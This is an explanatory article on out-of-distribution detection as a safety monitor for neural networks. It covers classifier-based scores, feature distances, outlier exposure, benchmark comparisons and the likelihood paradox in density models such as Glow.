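# Out-of-distribution detection as a monitor for neural networks

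## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what is a monitor for one asked to do?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century. The present name dates from 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Developers train most models on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model receives in use will follow the same distribution as its training data, but this assumption often fails in deployment.

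A neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no output for "neither", even when the photograph shows an aeroplane. Its last step turns its two outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a classifier may label the aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain the features that separate cats from dogs. The training did not reward the network for learning what separates either animal from an aircraft.

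A monitor is a component that watches a deployed model's inputs or internal activations and raises an alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies monitoring for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It distinguishes three things a monitor might check: whether the aircraft is operating in the conditions its designers specified (the "operational design domain"), whether the image resembles the training data (OOD detection proper), and whether the network is about to make a mistake. Dario and colleagues stress that resemblance to the training data is only a rough proxy for correctness, because a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

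### The reference distribution and the inspected distribution

Normal inputs follow a reference distribution, p. A monitor has only a finite reference sample from p, usually the training set or some validation data. The inputs that arrive in use follow an inspected distribution, q, which equals p if nothing has changed.

The density p(x) is the distribution's probability per unit volume near the point x. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which inputs near x are more common in the inspected data than in the reference. If the ratio is 1 everywhere, the two distributions are the same.

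In the simplest case, each input is a single number and the reference distribution is a standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is 0.399 at the centre and 0.0044 at x = 3, ninety times lower. About 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. That interval is the dense region, or bulk, and everything outside it is the tail. A reference sample of 1,000 points will have around 50 beyond ±1.96, about three beyond ±3, and most likely none beyond ±4.

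Ruff and colleagues base their formal definition of an anomaly on this picture. They take the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the probability, say 95%, and count everything outside it as anomalous. The smallest region is a natural choice, but not the only possible one. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a normal curve. For instance, one could call values between −0.063 and 0.063 abnormal, since that interval also holds 5% of the probability.

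Density also depends on the coordinates. Replacing each x with its percentile under p spreads the same inputs evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and there is no longer a tail. The density ratio does not change, as Li and colleagues note, because the new coordinates rescale p and q by the same factor at each point.

The choice of coordinates matters in practice because many detectors measure density or distance in feature space rather than on raw pixels. Feature space is the space of a network's internal representations, often those of the last layer before the output. As an example of why detectors use it, Ruff and colleagues note that a white cat can lie closer to a dog than to other cats in raw pixels.

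### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

Being rare under p is different from being drawn from another distribution. With cats as the reference, Ruff and colleagues call a dog an anomaly, because a different process produced it. They call a LaPerm, an uncommon breed of cat, an outlier, because it is rare but still belongs to p. They then drop the distinction because, they say, the detection methods are essentially the same for both. That is a fair description of the methods, but it means that a method which flags low density will flag the LaPerm and may fail to flag the dog.

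Numbers make the gap plain. Li and colleagues use a standard normal reference and OOD inputs from a normal curve of the same width centred on 2. If every inspected input comes from that second curve, the densities at five points are these:

| x | p(x) | q(x) | q(x)/p(x) | Share of normal inputs at least as far from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 | 0.27% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 | 100% |
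| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | 55 | 0.27% |

The points −3 and 3 are equally rare under p, but an input at 3 is 55 times as common in the foreign source as in the reference, while an input at −3 is some 3,000 times less common there. If only one inspected input in a hundred comes from the foreign source, then by Bayes' rule the input at 3 has a probability of about 36% of being foreign, and the input at −3 about three in a million. Rarity alone cannot separate the two cases because in general, as Li and colleagues put it, p(x) by itself gives no information about the ratio.

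Conversely, an anomaly can fall in the dense region. The foreign source in the table will occasionally produce an input at 0.3, which is foreign even though its position is not unusual under p.

Definitions of OOD differ. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) consider a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain the designers specified. A European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside that domain, but they still count it as OOD with respect to the model, because the model may never have learned it. This makes sense to a safety engineer, since both signs are dangerous, but a statistician would call the European sign a rare draw from p and an alarm on it a false alarm.

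### Judging one input

A monitor that judges single inputs gives each one a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Here, higher scores mean more unusual inputs. The threshold normally comes from the scores of reference data. For example, setting it at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal inputs lets 95% of them through.

Suppose five normal inputs score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.1, and three OOD inputs score 0.9, 1.8 and 2.6. If the monitor flags scores above 2.0, it catches one of the three OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on one of the five normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 catches all three OOD inputs but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds, and equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher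 than a random normal one. Here the OOD input scores higher in twelve of the fifteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

For the two normal curves in the table, a monitor built from the exact p that scores each input by its distance from 0 reaches an AUROC of 0.855 and detects 52% of the foreign inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. A monitor that scores each input by x itself, so that only large positive values count as suspicious, reaches 0.921 and detects 64% at the same false-positive rate. The second monitor is a worse model of normal inputs, since it rates −3 as the most normal point in the table, but it performs better because its score relies on a correct guess about where the foreign inputs lie.

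The false-positive rate at the operator's chosen threshold determines how much of a burden false alarms will be, but an AUROC does not specify that rate. Hodge and colleagues therefore want the requirement for a detector to state both a detection rate and a false-positive rate. Papers differ on what counts as a false positive. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their false positive is an OOD input that passes as normal, whereas a false alarm is a normal input flagged as OOD. The common figure "FPR95" often follows their convention. In Li and colleagues, it is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when 95% of normal inputs pass.

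### Judging a batch

The other task is to decide whether a whole batch of inputs differs from the reference sample. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same (p = q), and the test raises an alarm when the data would be too surprising if that were true. The false-positive rate is now the share of normal batches that set off an alarm, and power is the probability of an alarm when a given departure is present. Rabanser and colleagues note that with a batch of one, the problem reduces to anomaly detection.

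Pooling inputs can make a small shift easier to detect. Suppose the inputs normally follow a standard normal distribution, and their mean then rises by half a standard deviation. A monitor that checks one input at a time and flags large values, with a 5% false-positive rate, flags only 13% of the shifted inputs. A test on the average of 25 inputs, with a 5% false-positive rate per batch, detects the shift in 80% of batches.

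A batch can be abnormal even when none of its members is. Ruff and colleagues call this a group anomaly. Suppose that 50 inputs in a batch of 1,000 come from a faulty process that always produces values between 0.49 and 0.51. The density there is higher than at 62% of normal inputs, so a density score will pass all 50. But the batch has about 57 inputs in that interval, when only about seven would be expected under p.

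A batch test cannot identify which individual inputs are OOD, a limitation Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework, and it has to wait for the batch to fill. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared batch and single-input monitors on aerial photographs. They trained a classifier on one collection of scenes and then tested it on an independently gathered collection with equivalent labels, on which its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six single-input methods separated the two collections with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Their FPR95 ranged from 0.83 to 0.88, which is poor whichever collection is treated as the positive class.

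The batch tests in Almansour and Tonguz worked on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images and generally detected more shifts as the windows grew. One test did well even at 16 images, while another rarely detected a shift in windows that small. The setting favoured batch tests because every image in a shifted window came from the new collection. The detection rate also counts only shifted windows, so it measures power but not false alarms. For a drone that must react within milliseconds, the wait for 64 images may matter more than either power or false alarms. Hodge and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor must detect both sudden and gradual changes, since a lighting failure in a warehouse happens at once, while plants growing around a farm robot change its inputs over weeks.

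### Kinds of departure

A semantic shift introduces new categories, while a covariate shift changes the inputs but not their correct labels. For a classifier trained on daytime photos of cats and dogs, a photo of an aeroplane is a semantic shift and a photo of a cat at night is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A car's vision system needs a semantic detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown object, and a covariate detector to flag darkness, in which it may recognise familiar objects less well.

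Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift should count as OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, reserves the term for inputs whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. Li and colleagues add that for mild covariate shifts, such as scans from another hospital, many users would prefer that the model handle the inputs well rather than have a monitor flag them.

Even a semantic boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs can be hard to find in real data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images used to train classifiers, found that several studies had used receipts and business cards as OOD examples. The collection already had receipts in its "budget" category and business cards under "resume". The later researchers could not check the category definitions because the collection's creators had never published any.

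"Near" and "far" describe how much an OOD input resembles the reference data. In *OpenOOD*, near-OOD data differ from the training set only in category, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-100, small photographs of other everyday objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a harder case, "adjacent" OOD, where normal and OOD inputs may share nearly all their features, as when two photographs show the same face with different expressions.

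Changes also differ in how much of the data they affect. A localised anomaly is a small excess of inputs in one region of input or feature space, like the 50 inputs near 0.5. The inspected distribution is then a mixture, q = (1 − ε)p + εa, where a is the distribution of the anomalies and ε, the anomaly fraction, is their share of the inspected inputs. A global domain shift, such as a new camera or a new hospital, changes most or all inputs, though perhaps each only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or all of the inputs in their experiments. The smallest detectable change depends heavily on the share of inputs affected.

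A covariate or semantic shift can affect many inputs or only a few. For example, one failing camera in a fleet of fifty causes a covariate shift that affects few inputs, and a new road sign that appears on only one street causes a semantic shift that also affects few.

### After an alarm

The simplest response to an out-of-distribution input is to refuse to handle it. Yang and colleagues give the examples of a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie instead of classifying it as a dish, and a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control. Hodge and colleagues describe switching to a safe fallback mode with reduced performance when no human is available. If the environment has changed permanently, such as when a road layout changes, engineers have to retrain the model and the detector and revise the safety case that depends on them.

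The right response to an alarm depends on the kind of shift that triggered it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists denoising the input, discarding it and retraining as responses suited to different shifts, but a yes-or-no alarm does not distinguish between those shifts. Many shifts are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues propose checking for this by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from reference ones, having someone label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and comparing those labels with the deployed model's answers. If the model still gets them right, the shift is probably harmless.

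## How do scores from a trained classifier judge a single input?

A neural network that classifies images works in two stages. Its inner layers turn the picture x into a list of numbers, the feature vector z(x), and its last layer turns z(x) into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

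Most OOD scores use the logits, the features or both. Developers can compute them for a trained classifier without retraining it, so they take little work to add.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the probability of the predicted class, or maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treat a low value as a sign that an input is misclassified or OOD. Using 1 − max p_k(x) instead gives more unusual inputs higher scores. They did not claim that the probability is a trustworthy measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class had an average probability of 91%. The score still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually produced even higher probabilities.

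Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, wanted to keep the information in their overall size. Their energy score, in its simplest form, is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. Higher energy means a more unusual input. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits produces these logits:

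| Input | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photo of a cat | 9, 3, 1 | 0.997 | −9.00 |
| A photo with a cat and a dog | 8, 8, 1 | 0.500 | −8.69 |
| An aeroplane | 5, −1, −3 | 0.997 | −5.00 |

The softmax score ranks the photo with two animals as the most unusual and does not separate the aeroplane from the clear cat. The energy score ranks the aeroplane as the most unusual. Liu and colleagues report a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A normal photo and a picture of a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

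An OOD input need not have small logits, however. Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks the density of the inputs and is high where data are rare. Ordinary classification training does not enforce this, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes the energy but not the loss. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on six OOD collections, the FPR95, here the share of OOD inputs that passed as normal, fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on house numbers and on photographs of textures.

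### Distances in feature space

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work with the features instead. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

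M(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the class means are (0, 0) for cats and (6, 0) for dogs. Inputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the cat mean in ordinary distance, but their scores are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The input at (0, 2) scores higher because its second feature is four standard deviations from both class means.

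If each class had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance Σ, a larger M(x) would mean a lower density under the nearest class. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a classifier of the same form as softmax. A softmax classifier's features could therefore be Gaussian, but the classifier can work well even if they aren't.

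Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the assumption about shape. The monitor stores the features of the reference sample and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest of them. Suppose the stored cats are at (−2, 0.3), (−1, −0.4), (0, 0.1), (1, 0.5) and (2, −0.2), and k is 2. The two cats closest to an input at (2, 0) are 0.20 and 1.12 away, so its score is 1.12. For an input at (0, 2), they are 1.80 and 1.90 away, so its score is 1.90. With k = 1, a single stray point in the reference sample could make a foreign input look normal, and a larger k reduces that risk. The method requires storage and search time. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) count 1.28 million stored vectors in *TriScore* for ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

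Early results for feature distances were very good. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.899 for softmax and 0.939 for the plain Mahalanobis score. They reached 0.991 by slightly perturbing each input and combining distances from several layers. This multi-layer version has done much worse on harder tests. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, *BootOOD* (2025) lists its AUROC as 0.66 on far-OOD data and 0.47 on near-OOD data, which is slightly worse than guessing.

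### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. Developers collect a set of outliers, images that belong to none of the normal classes, and train the network to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = average over normal data of CE(f(x), y) + α × average over outliers of CE(f(x′), u)

CE is cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), y is the correct label, u gives every class the same probability, and the constant α sets the weight of the outliers. With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 adds a loss of 3.08, while one that gets a third for each class adds 1.10, the lowest value possible. After training, the developer can use the ordinary softmax score.

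Liu and colleagues also trained the energy directly, adding a penalty when a normal input had high energy or an outlier had low energy. They took their outliers from a large collection of web images, after removing those that appear in CIFAR. In the same six tests, the share of OOD inputs that passed as normal fell to 8.5% with outlier exposure and to 3.3% with energy training.

These are large gains, but they depend on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that energy training, at its theoretical optimum, is equivalent to training a two-way classifier to separate the normal data from the chosen outliers. The resulting score reflects a density ratio between the normal data and the developer's outliers, which stand in for the unknown source of foreign inputs. If the real foreign inputs differ from those outliers, the ratio may be of little use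 for detecting them.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues object to using a trained classifier's scores to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because they think these scores don't measure the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. In their view, a feature distance only measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and scores from the logits only measure how unsure the classifier is about the label.

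Their clearest demonstration uses a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, its features for them overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur or legs alone, which dogs also have.

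A toy model with three classes might exaggerate the problem, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet-1K: two ResNets and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The OOD images came from three collections: textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains categories from the larger ImageNet-21K outside the 1,000 training classes. For each pair of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both normal and OOD images. Even with these labels, which no real monitor has, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections from normal images.

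The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary through feature space, and a curved one might do better. The Mahalanobis score, for example, has curved boundaries. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. Still, the oracle is a demanding standard because it has access to the answers and a monitor doesn't. Its failures suggest that much of the needed information is missing from the features or hard to extract from them.

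The other source of error is irrelevant features, which obscure the useful ones. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the normal and OOD features together to find the directions in which they vary most. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever number gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle. But the best directions differed from one OOD collection to another. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. A developer who does not know what kind of OOD inputs will arrive therefore cannot choose the best directions in advance.

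#### Ambiguous normal inputs

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, like the photo with a cat and a dog in the table above. A good classifier should be unsure which label to give them, even though they come from the same distribution as the training data. When Li and colleagues tested how well scores from the logits separate only these images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

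In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show that some classifier scores are less prone than the softmax score to confusing hard inputs with OOD ones. They ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different method. The softmax score separated OOD images from correctly classified normal images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified normal images with only 0.677. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.891 and 0.840. GRAM, a score built from feature statistics across many layers, reached 0.897 in both comparisons.

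#### Confident mistakes

The opposite error occurs when a classifier assigns high confidence to a foreign input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold can separate the two groups. Larger networks have the same problem with some inputs. For a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the "striped" pictures in the texture collection had scores similar to those of normal images. The energy score did no better on these pictures than softmax, even though it is less closely tied to uncertainty about the label.

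Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so about two-thirds of the OOD images passed as normal. Li and colleagues found a similar result with text. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their OOD data came from a second collection for the same task, drawn from image captions. At least 95% of the new examples passed, so the score did no better than random guessing. This result counts less against the score than the dog example does, because the task and labels stayed the same (a covariate shift).

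### Scale, ensembles and more outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied data do better, as we would expect if missing features cause the failures. In Li and colleagues' results for ImageNet-OOD, 77% of OOD images passed under the softmax score with a ResNet-50, compared with 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The oracle's error also shrank, but slowly, and was still above 5% for the largest network. The best practical score still performed much worse than the oracle.

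Pre-training may improve detection partly because the network has already seen the test images, even though they are out-of-distribution for the final classifier. Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

Ensembles address a different kind of uncertainty. A developer trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning, expecting them to agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement reflects a shortage of data. With unlimited normal data, the networks would all agree, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian method that represents many possible versions of a network's last layer. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of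 a single network. The experiment kept the features fixed, so it does not show how quickly full ensembles, whose members also learn different features, would lose their advantage.

Li and colleagues confirm that outlier exposure improves detection of most new categories, but they also found that it made a network worse at classifying mildly changed images that it should have handled. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another that also learned to be unsure about outliers from Tiny ImageNet. The second network detected most kinds of OOD image better, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from its outliers. Its accuracy was more than 10% lower on pictures of the ten normal classes that were corrupted or came from a different source.

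Another option is to add an explicit class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that the scores often work, and that better training can improve the features they depend on. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective without using any outliers. For each training image, the method measures the average distance of the image's features from the boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes, then divides the logits by that distance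 before applying softmax. In ordinary training, a network can reduce its loss by making its features and logits larger, and the division removes most of that incentive.

They tested the method on the OpenOOD benchmark, with these AUROCs:

| Normal data | Score | Training | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | Standard | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | New objective | 0.929 | 0.967 |
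| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | Standard | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | New objective | 0.926 | 0.966 |
| ImageNet-1K | Softmax | Standard | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet-1K | Softmax | New objective | 0.769 | 0.932 |

With the new objective, the softmax score performs as well as the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the earlier training had limited the softmax score's performance. On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain is on far-OOD images. The near-OOD figure is an average over two collections, and results improved on one and worsened on the other.

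Pre-training on images with captions gives a similar pattern. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a method based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their descriptions. With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, the method scores 0.967 on textures, compared with 0.915 for Ding and colleagues. On NINCO, a near-OOD collection, it scores 0.842, compared with their 0.832. CLIP was trained on a vast range of captioned pictures, so it has probably already seen many of the OOD categories.

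The near-OOD results would mean many false alarms in practice. With Ding and colleagues' objective on ImageNet, a threshold that catches 95% of near-OOD images also flags about 65% of normal ones. If 100 out of 10,000 images were near-OOD, the monitor would catch 95 of them and raise about 6,400 false alarms. For far-OOD images, the objective lowers the false-positive rate at 95% detection to 28%, from 51% with standard training.

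The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 existing detectors on four architectures trained on ImageNet-1K. For three of the scores, the table shows the AUROC averaged over near and far OOD, with the share of normal images flagged at 95% detection in brackets:

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.81 (59%) | 0.87 (47%) | 0.80 (67%) | 0.82 (60%) |
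| Energy | 0.83 (53%) | 0.92 (38%) | 0.71 (89%) | 0.77 (79%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.81 (53%) | 0.90 (35%) | 0.82 (51%) | 0.80 (53%) |

Energy is the best of the three scores on the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, and the worst on the two transformers. More elaborate scores are no more reliable across networks. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the energy, had the highest AUROC of any score on ResNet-50, at 0.89, but only 0.67 on ViT-B/16.

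Training methods have a similar effect within a single architecture. Krumpl and colleagues attribute 34% of the variation in AUROC to how different the OOD data were, and 21% to the particular pairing of detector and trained network. Neither the detector nor the network alone explained as much. They also found that detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. Several leading scores did best on the standard network, which researchers usually use to develop and test them.

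These benchmarks show how well a score separates ImageNet or CIFAR from a few known collections. The results support Li and colleagues' critics on far-OOD images, which usually do produce unusual features or logits, but are closer to what Li and colleagues would predict on near-OOD images. The benchmarks cannot give a detection rate for a source that nobody has collected. Choosing a detector's settings can also depend on OOD samples. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors that needed tuning on a validation set that included OOD images, which a developer preparing for unknown inputs would not have.

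## Why can a density model find an unfamiliar input likely?

A classifier learns features that help separate its classes, so those features may lack the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input. Developers can instead fit a density model to the reference sample without labels. The model estimates p(x) for any input, and the monitor flags inputs with low estimates. Developers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means maximizing the average of log p(x) over the training data. ("Likelihood" here means the density or probability that the fitted model gives to an input.) A density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere. Such a monitor would raise false alarms on rare normal inputs, but one would expect it to catch pictures of unrelated subjects.

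### The likelihood paradox

Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of monitor in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried it with deep networks and found that it can fail completely. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image into "latent" numbers with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, so p(x) can be computed exactly. Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

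| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for house numbers, so the gap was not caused by a few odd pictures. A monitor that flags low likelihoods would therefore do worse than chance.

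Nalisnick and colleagues also saw this reversal in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image in a few numbers and reconstructs it. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, because the gap was there throughout. The reversal went only one way, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

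Researchers have disagreed about the cause of these results for eight years. Nalisnick and colleagues offered a first explanation, that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but pixel values vary less in the house numbers. If log p(x) curves downwards away from the average image, a collection whose images are closer to the average gets a higher likelihood. They showed, using an approximation they call crude, that this should happen in a simplified Glow whatever its parameters. Moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood, as the explanation predicts.

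Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reduce the idea to one dimension. In their example, reference inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and foreign inputs come from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The average of log p(x) is −1.42 for reference inputs and −0.92 for foreign ones. A monitor that flags low density has an AUROC of 0.06, although its model of p is exact. The example proves that the reversal can occur without any error in the model, but not that it occurred for this reason with house numbers. That depends on whether house numbers lie in a region where the true CIFAR-10 distribution is dense, which is the main point of dispute between the other explanations.

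### Typical sets and typicality tests

In high dimensions, the most likely point can be one that a sample practically never contains. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the origin is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − r²/2

With d = 1,000, the log-density is −919 at the origin and −1,419 at r = 31.6, so the density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times higher. But there is very little space near the origin. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), and their product peaks at r = √999, or about 31.6. The radius of a sample has a standard deviation of only 0.7, so almost every sample lies between 29.5 and 33.7.

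Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that something similar happens with images. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them high likelihood. They proposed checking whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, the inputs whose log-density is close to the average under the model. In the normal example, the typical set is the shell with a radius of about 31.6, and the origin is outside it.

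Their typicality test compares the average of −log p(x) over a batch with the average over the training data, and flags the batch if the two differ by too much in either direction. To set the threshold, they drew many batches from held-out normal images and measured how much the average varied. The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged. The test also flagged between 1% and 5% of normal batches.

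| Model and training data | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last two rows use the same images but different models. PixelCNN happened to give letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so a test that uses only likelihoods cannot reliably tell them apart. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, likewise gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of likelihoods as faces. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) add the practical objection that inputs seldom arrive in batches that are all normal or all foreign.

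The success with house numbers does not show that they resemble the point at the origin. If their latent numbers lay unusually close to the origin, their latent density would be higher than that of CIFAR-10 images. In the standard Glow it was slightly lower, and the high likelihood came from the other term in the formula for p(x), which measures how much the network stretches space around the image. A test that used only the distance from the latent shell flagged just 35% of house-number batches, even with 25 images in each. The shell explanation fits the simplified Glow better, because that model stretches space by the same amount for every image, so only the latent density can explain its reversal.

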